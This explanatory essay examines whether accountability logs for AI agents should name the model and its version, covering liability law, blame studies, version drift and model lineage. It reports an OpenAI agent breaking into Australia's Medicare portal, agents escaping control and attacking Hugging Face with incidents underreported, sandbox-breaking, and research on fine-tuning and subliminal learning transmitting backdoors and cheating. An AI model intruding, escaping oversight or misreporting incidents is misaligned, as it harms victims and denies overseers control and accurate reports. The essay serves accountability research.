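If the log of the order for 900 units lists Alder or Birch, Alice may find it easier to avoid responsibility for the mistake. The Bitcoin Core contributor l0rinc had a similar worry about listing AI tools as authors, and this worry is one of the main reasons for wanting only a human name in the record. People who want the AI recorded too expect this to make responsibility clearer. If the log contains only Alice's name, she has to answer for everything, including a model upgrade the operator made two days earlier, and nobody thinks to ask the operator whether it tested the new version.

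An excuse that fails in court can still persuade a manager or the public. Courts decide who pays by asking who had a duty and who was careless, but colleagues and newspaper readers can blame whomever they like.

### The defence that the AI acted by itself

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

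The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)*, gives the examples of an AI that misdiagnoses a patient or produces defamatory text. California already requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. But a defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force came between their conduct and the injury, and a developer or user might have tried to argue that an autonomous AI was such a force. The analysis lists labour unions among the bill's supporters, and TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

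The section still allows a defendant to bring evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity" (their share of the blame). Its wording covers Birch's developer, a supplier that trained Birch further and the operator whose agent relied on it. Each can argue that the others were at fault, although none can use the software's autonomy as a defence.

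Suppose the manufacturer sues the operator for carelessness over the 900 units. In California, the operator can't argue in its defence that its agents settled on 900 by themselves, so naming the model doesn't excuse it. But it can argue that the stock agent's supplier was at fault for selling a forecasting agent that adds zeros, and for that it needs a record that the figure came from the stock agent, running Birch version 5. The same record could help the manufacturer if Birch's developer had warned its customers about version 5 a month earlier, because the operator could then have foreseen the error.

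The word "entity" could become important if legislators create companies run by AI. A defendant presumably can't assign a share of the fault to Alder today, because Alder is neither a person nor a legal entity. An A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose, would be a legal entity. A defendant might then blame the A-corp for what the section forbids defendants to blame on the AI, though the A-corp would have some assets to pay its share.

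### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian small-claims case shows that a tribunal may need to know little about the AI. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights. The chatbot suggested that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

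In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

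Nobody identified the model, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what sort of chatbot it was. Rivers needed to know whose website the chatbot was on and what it had told Moffatt, which Rivers learned from a screenshot Moffatt had kept. Air Canada relied on terms in its contract without producing them, and it gave no figure for what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers assumed that any such figure would not have helped the airline and accepted the fare Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

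The case supports the view that the record need only identify the accountable person or company, at least where a customer has a complaint against one company. But it was a small claim in which an employee represented the airline, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also didn't involve a claim against a supplier, where the model's name would be useful. If Air Canada had bought the chatbot from another firm and wanted its money back, it would have had to show whose software produced the answer. And Alice could not have copied the exchange from a screen, as Moffatt did, because her agents worked out the quantity between themselves.

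### Passing responsibility down the chain

Australia's parliament may adopt the same principle for agents generally. A joint committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely's paraphrase of Recommendation 22 in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026), the law must be able to hold people and companies accountable when AI agents do tasks that those people or companies would otherwise be responsible for. Dynamic Business reports in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* that none of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet.

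Neely, who writes about business and accountability, concludes that because the agent will never be the defendant, the company has to be able to prove who authorised a transaction, within what limits, and what happened. Neely wouldn't ask for such records for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, only for one that spends money, commits the business to something or advises customers. Alice's agent does at least the first two.

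Neely gives the example of a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could make refunds of under $25. An $18 refund went through, but the limit, which was outside the model's control, blocked a $40 one. A record of this would include the AI but would mostly be about a human decision, since somebody chose the $25 limit. If the manufacturer's log contained the limit on Alice's agent and the name of the person who set it, an auditor could ask that person why the limit allowed an order of ten times the usual quantity.

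A rule that some person or company must be accountable still leaves open which one. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) says that the large companies that develop AI systems have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy them. Those organisations often have less power and fewer resources, and they are not best placed to notice risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm.

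A log that names only the accountable party suits the arrangement that the committee criticises. If fifty manufacturers each paid for an order that Birch had inflated, each log would name only that manufacturer's purchasing manager. Adding the model to each log wouldn't undo a contract that protects Birch's developer, but it would let the manufacturers, or a regulator, discover that they had all paid for the same fault.

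### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk or has been substantially modified, and monitor it once it is in use. The provider and the deploying organisation must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

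Article 12 doesn't require logs to record the model version. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result, which is the only identity the article requires.

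Elsewhere, the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to give the system's version and explain how it relates to earlier ones. An investigator with the documentation and a timestamp could work out which version was probably running, much as Alice's employer could from the operator's upgrade history. A log also seems unlikely to help anyone notice a substantial modification if nothing in it changes when the provider replaces the model. A cautious provider might therefore log the version, but the Act does not clearly require it.

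Ordering factory parts is not on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably would not cover Alice's order. Under the Act's original timetable, they would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

### The moral crumple zone

Legal rules that keep a human responsible can still place responsibility on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, that person absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

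One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, lost control. Automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when their instruments were unreliable, but it was easy to call the crash pilot error. Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their news coverage, which is enough to show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

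Alice is well placed to become a crumple zone. A rule that she answers for every order would cover one that she never saw, from a model she didn't choose. Adding "Alder, version 2" to the log would help her a little. It would help more to record what she could have done about the order:

```
09:12  order placed, part 7731, quantity 900
       user: alice
       agent: purchasing, run 4417
       model: Alder, version 2
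       shown to alice before sending: no
       last model change: 2 days earlier, by the operator
       alice told of the change: no
```

This version gives Alice an honest defence and shows the operator's part in the mistake. It would also count against her if the "shown to alice" entry was "yes, approved after 2 seconds". The worry that an AI entry gives people an excuse applies mainly to a log that names the model but records nothing about human control.

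### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

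This is evidence against the fear that people escape blame when an AI is involved. If Birch supplied the figure of 900 and Alice carelessly approved it, onlookers might blame her too much, and blame Birch and the companies behind it too little. Awad and colleagues similarly worried that juries would under-react to faults in automated cars.

Hohenstein and Jung found the opposite effect in *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020). Participants talked through a messaging app, which suggested AI-written replies to some of them. When a conversation went badly, participants held their human partner less responsible if the app had been suggesting replies, and assigned some of the blame to the AI instead.

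The results may differ because participants judging the car accidents knew exactly what each driver had done wrong, while those in the chats could not easily tell whether an awkward message was the partner's own or the software's suggestion. If so, an AI's involvement excuses people mostly when nobody can tell who did what. That would favour an entry that lists what the LLM did, as Hildenbrand wanted for the Linux kernel, over a vague one such as "Assisted-by: LLM". Neither experiment tested this explanation, and a fatal crash differs from an awkward chat in many other ways.

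People may also behave worse if they can act through an AI. Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie.

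That is a large effect, and it supports the suspicion that an AI gives people an excuse to act dishonestly. But the participants had this excuse without any log, so leaving the AI out of the record would not have removed it. Recording the goal each person set might have removed it, because the record would then have shown who chose profit over accuracy.

None of these experiments varied the contents of a record. A direct test would cost little. Researchers could show separate groups the same mistaken order with different versions of the log line, from "user: alice" to the full list of agents and models, and ask each group how much Alice, the operator and the two developers should pay. They could also tell real purchasing managers in advance which version of the log line their company would keep, and count how many wrong orders the managers caught.

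### The Medicare breach

At about four or five in the morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

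Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the break-in. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for about 35 hours. The prime minister's office found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

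In the email, OpenAI's security team wrote that "an OpenAI model" had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. The team reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) recounts that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office later referred to "a rogue AI agent" when describing the incident. Both descriptions make the AI the subject of the sentence, as one would expect an excuse to do.

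It didn't work as one. OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to the parliamentary inquiry in October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon also said that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of such incidents. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), criticises OpenAI for disclosing the breach late and for the way it did so. The review also faults the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and were poor at recognising something new.

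So far, being held answerable has meant criticism and an apology. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting by a deadline, but this created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The recommendations also include options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such offences usually punish a company for lacking reasonable safeguards, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which would be difficult when nobody told the agent to break in.

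OpenAI's records decided the matter. Services Australia appears to have learned of the break-in only from OpenAI's email, and then spent several days confirming the weakness in its own portal. OpenAI could trace the break-in to one of its agents and to the task that agent was working on. This is good evidence that a detailed record of an agent's actions can lead to the company responsible. But OpenAI held the record itself, needed almost two months to find the relevant part, and took another month to tell the victim. The review acknowledges this problem, noting that developers have the greatest visibility of how their models behave.

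### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different incident, the July attack by hundreds of its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and lists "Does 1-100", the usual placeholder for people or companies that the state may identify later. It does not list any agent or model as a party.

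Bonta's lawyers reject the excuse that the AI acted autonomously. They write that talk of the attack has evoked "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", and they call it "OpenAI's attack". They allege that it was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, with safeguards missing, in an environment with known types of weakness and too little oversight. They also allege that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and noticed its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. Section 1714.46 leaves open several issues, including foreseeability, so a defendant who can't blame the AI's autonomy would probably contest whether the harm was foreseeable.

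No court has ruled on these allegations. In a reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has strengthened. It does not argue that the agents, rather than OpenAI, should answer for the attack.

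The two sides also disagree about records. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

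The number of incidents could affect what OpenAI pays. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each loss of control as one violation by both defendants, they would owe a total of $400,000 for 80 incidents or $135,000 for 27. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations. But if the count is based on incidents, the state needs records that distinguish one incident from another, and naming the company in each record would not be enough.

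In both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack, officials had a fairly detailed account of what AI agents had done, and they used it to press OpenAI harder. Responsibility was easy to assign, however, because OpenAI had trained the models, run the agents and set the tasks, so there was no other developer, operator or principal to blame. With Alice's order, the manufacturer, the operator, the stock agent's supplier and two model developers could each blame another, and the manufacturer would need the names of the agents and models just to know whom to ask first.

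## How much behaviour changes between versions and passes down to derived models

From the names Alder and Birch, the manufacturer would know which developers to ask about the 900 units. Adding "version 2" after Alder's name helps only if version 2 behaves differently from version 1, and Birch's ancestry matters only if models inherit faults from the models they were derived from. Researchers have evidence on both points, but most of it comes from tests involving exam questions and favourite animals, not purchase orders.

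### Same test, different version

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Mythos model Anthropic released in November 2026 is less prone than before to breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. If a Mythos agent did break out, a log that recorded only "Mythos" would not show which version had done it.

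*DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on excerpts from people's conversations with AI. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70% of the relevant excerpts, GPT-4o in 30% and GPT-4.1 in 20%. Model size can also matter. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence in 51% of the relevant excerpts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 32%.

A newer version of a model can improve in some areas and get worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model does better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

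*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked to. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

A successor to that study used current models and took more care to rule out chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026, asking each model each question 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, which produced no false changes. These are their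 results for the two consecutive upgrades:

| Upgrade | Test | Average score | Questions better | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
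| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved performance on some questions and worsened it on others, even where the average rose. An operator could therefore truthfully tell the manufacturer that Alder version 2 scores higher than version 1, even if version 2 is worse at ordering parts.

The fall in instruction-following from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol came almost entirely from changes in format. It shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a more lenient scorer that ignored surface details. A person reading the answers might never notice such a change, but an agent's output often goes straight into another program. If a new version wrote "90.0" instead of "90", a purchasing system that ignored decimal points would order 900.

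The percentages in the table probably overstate the changes in routine work. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, since a question that every model always answers correctly can't reveal a change. But their 20-point threshold would miss an agent that used to get every order right and now gets one in ten wrong, a drop that would matter to any purchasing manager.

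*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge search results and found substantial changes between versions in all six model families, though minor updates could be steadier. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five upgrades it examined changed how severely models marked essays. The direction varied even within one family, so an investigator could not have guessed from the version numbers whether the newer model was stricter.

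### When the name stays the same

A version field can also fail to record a change. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT models, with another model playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They reached one of the models through the service name "gpt-5-chat-latest", and its behaviour completely reversed between tests two months apart. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a provider can point such a name at an updated version without changing the name. An operator that logged this name as the model would not have recorded the upgrade.

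Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API (the interface programmers use) as on ChatGPT's website. They assumed that both used the same underlying model, as OpenAI's documentation suggests. If so, the difference came from the software or instructions around the model, and the model's version alone would not have explained it.

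A model's answers can also vary when the model has not changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but failed one of them the next day. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but with so few attempts it could also have been ordinary variation. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues measured how often a version's answers differed when it was asked again, and got figures of 2.8% and 7.0%.

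The opposite problem is one model with two names. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If somebody found a fault in the shared weights, a search of the logs for "Mythos" would miss every action by Fable. Logging an identifier for the weights, with a separate entry for the safeguards, would avoid this.

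### What further training changes

A company that fine-tunes a model usually wants to change one thing and keep the rest. Kaplan's review of earlier work shows that this often fails. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made one model give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. But the effect can be small. When another researcher fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to 0.68%.

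Kaplan's own experiment used medical advice as training data and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. As that share rose, one of the two models, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted steadily towards self-interested answers and compliance with harmful requests. The other, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. The change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, however, the same weights showed a steady shift like Llama's.

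The experiment used two small models and deliberate damage, so it does not establish how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such shifts. But it shows that a fault can seem absent from a derived model and then appear when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. A log meant for comparing versions should therefore include the reasoning setting.

For Birch, this means that a clean test of the base model would not clear the version trained on warehouse data.

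### How a trait can pass through a list of numbers

When a developer distils one model into another, one would expect the student to learn only what the teacher's output contains. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that it can learn more than that, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment in four steps:

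1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answers "cat" much more often than before, although no cat appeared anywhere in its training data.

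The usual explanation relies on the teacher and student having started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets it out for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Call the direction in which this training moved the teacher's weights u (a vector of length 1), and the distance it moved them e. The student begins where the teacher began. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by d. The squared distance between student and teacher is then:

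```
before:   e²
after:    e² − 2e(d·u) + |d|²
```

The term d·u measures how far the student moved in the teacher's direction. If it is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer, because halving the step halves d·u but quarters |d|². Suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at 0, and the teacher's training moves the first to 1. If learning the numbers moves the student's weights to 0.3 and 0.2, its squared distance from the teacher falls from 1 to 0.53.

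d·u should be positive even though the student is only learning numbers, because the change that made the teacher like cats also slightly altered which numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers by adjusting the same weights in a similar way, which also gives it some of the liking for cats. In a model with different starting weights, the same adjustment might have nothing to do with cats.

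### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning comes mostly from LoRA, a training method that trains only an adapter. In their tests, the effect was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model chose "wolf" 9% of the time before training. After training, it chose "wolf" 50% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in training, and 13% of the time when tested without one.

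Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with Nief and colleagues about the training method. They got the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. A few of these still showed large increases, up to 61 points.

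Shared ancestry therefore makes the effect far stronger, at least in Pythia. The gap was smaller in OLMo, another family of open models, where the medians were 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different initial weights and training text.

The effect can transmit more than a preference for an animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired a backdoor, a tendency to cheat in agent tasks and better letter counting, but only in some set-ups. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text raised one student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and by almost as much when the text contradicted that preference. The paper concludes that filtering the training data for content is not enough, and suggests tracking where the data came from and testing the model that generated it. Listing distillation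 teachers in the lineage record would show which model that was.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. An investigator who tests a descendant only for its teacher's exact fault may therefore miss a related one.

For a fault like the extra zero, ordinary training on wrong answers is probably a greater danger than subliminal learning. If Hazel's developer trained it on Alder's answers and some contained inflated quantities, Hazel could learn the mistake directly, whatever weights it started from. Somebody checking the training data might catch the inflated quantities. Subliminal learning matters for faults that such a check would miss, and mostly where Hazel and Alder share a base model.

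### Family trees on Hugging Face

There are now too many derived models to trace them all by hand. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and links each one to its parents where the uploader had declared any. One of the smaller trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Only two of Granite's eighteen direct descendants had descendants of their own.

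Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as their licence, languages and task. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. Developers seem to change models in similar ways, for instance by narrowing a multilingual model to English. The task changed in 23% of cases. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases, often from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, which may breach the parent's terms.

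The census measured descriptions, not behaviour, so it can't show how often faults pass from parent to child. About two-thirds of the models had a model card, the document that describes a model's uses and risks. When a parent and its child both had a card, the parent's was on average about twice as long. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording that suggests software wrote them.

Derived models, the kind a company like the stock agent's supplier might produce, are therefore the least documented. An investigator who looks up a fourth-generation model named in a log entry may find only a few lines of automatically generated text and, if the uploader declared no parent, may be unable to tell which model it was derived from.

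### When a modifier becomes the provider under EU rules

A model's descent can also affect who has legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation, among other duties. If the stock agent's supplier made Birch by fine-tuning another firm's general-purpose model, either company might count as Birch's provider.

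The European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 on when someone who modifies an AI model becomes its provider. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant if the modifier uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission expects modifiers to pass this threshold only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

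If the modifier does not know the original figure and can't estimate it, fixed values apply, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The threshold is then a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models, or a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Suppose that training the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, that it has no systemic risk, and that the supplier used 10²³ operations to turn it into Birch:

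```
SUPPLIER KNOWS THE BASE MODEL'S FIGURE
threshold:       1/3 of 3 × 10²⁴  =  1 × 10²⁴
supplier used:   1 × 10²³
result:          below the threshold, not a provider

SUPPLIER DOES NOT KNOW AND CANNOT ESTIMATE IT
threshold:       1/3 of 10²³  =  3.3 × 10²²
supplier used:   1 × 10²³
result:          above the threshold, presumably a provider
```

The supplier did the same work in both cases, but its legal position depends on whether it knows how much compute went into training Birch's parent model. Companies therefore have a practical reason to ask for a lineage record that includes training compute.

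Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that unless the original provider has explicitly excluded the EU market, it keeps its duties when another company builds the model into a product for that market.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Kaplan's fine-tuning on harmful medical advice almost certainly used far less than a third of the original compute, yet it made both models less safe. As Orrick points out, the threshold also does not apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under EU law, Alder versions 1 and 2 could therefore be one model even if only version 2 adds zeros. The legal category helps identify who must keep the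 documents, but it can't replace a version field.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users with spotting references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi.

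Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base model accounted for roughly 25% of the total compute, eWeek reports. By that figure, Cursor added about three times the base model's original compute. The EU threshold is a third of the original compute, so Cursor added about nine times the threshold and would presumably be the provider of Composer 2 if the model falls under those rules. The Decoder instead describes the 25% as a share of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which would make the calculation less certain.

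Robinson also said that Composer 2's benchmark results differed from Kimi's because of the extra training. A different average score does not show that the model has lost Kimi's particular faults. A log that listed "Composer 2" would have been accurate, but a user who read a warning about Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to search for Composer 2. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the successor, Composer 2.5, also builds on Kimi K2.5, so the same omission would have affected two generations of the product.

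### Re-running a model after it has retired

An investigator who wants to know whether Alder version 1 would have questioned the 900 has to run version 1 again, and it may no longer be available. Xu and Wu note that companies selling access to models retire them on published schedules, and that customers must then switch or lose access. Access can also be lost in the middle of an investigation. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 for accounts like the researchers'. The researchers noticed within hours because they kept sending the model a fixed set of test prompts.

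Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Retired models could therefore be tested later, but the commitment does not give outsiders a way to test them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. The company later made Opus 3 an exception to its practice of shutting old models down entirely. The Decoder reports that Anthropic made no similar commitment for future models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

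A manufacturer in a dispute would therefore depend on the developer's cooperation, or on a court that could order it. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open model's files can run it. In both cases the investigator needs more than the weights, because the result may also depend on the system prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting and whatever the agent had read. The operator is more likely than the developer to have kept those.

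The same model may give different answers to the same request. Xu and Wu cite research that found this in ChatGPT even at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words. Causes include numerical rounding and the way some models route a request to different parts of their network. The three models that Xu and Wu tested do not let customers set the temperature.

One re-run therefore proves very little. If Birch version 5 adds a zero to one order in 50, a single repeat of Alice's request will almost certainly return 90, and the supplier could present this as evidence that its agent works. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 64% with 50 repeats and about 95% with 150.

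Repeated runs can also be used to compare versions. Suppose Alder version 1 questions an order for 900 in 80 of 100 runs, and version 2 does so in only 30. That would be strong evidence that the upgrade made the mistake more likely to get through, but it would not show that version 1 would have caught this particular order, since version 1 missed the mistake in 20 runs.

Xu and Wu published every response they collected, so that others can check the scoring without relying on models that the vendor may change. An operator can protect itself similarly by saving what its agents received and answered. If the stock agent's request and its reply of "900" are on file, nobody needs a working copy of Birch to find out what it answered that morning, only to find out how often it makes the same mistake.

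## Whether the record names the model that really acted

Sending Alice's request to Birch version 5 another 150 times would be pointless if a different model had produced the 900. The log could name the wrong model because somebody relied on the model's description of itself, a service passed the request to another model, or a supplier charged for Birch and ran a cheaper model. An investigator who trusted the name would test the wrong model and might blame the wrong developer.

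### Asking a model what it is

Asking the model is the easiest way to fill in the model field, but its answer is unreliable. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, probably because their training data included a lot of text from or about better-known models. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogued models that gave the wrong name or developer, claimed another model's abilities, or linked to another company's documentation.

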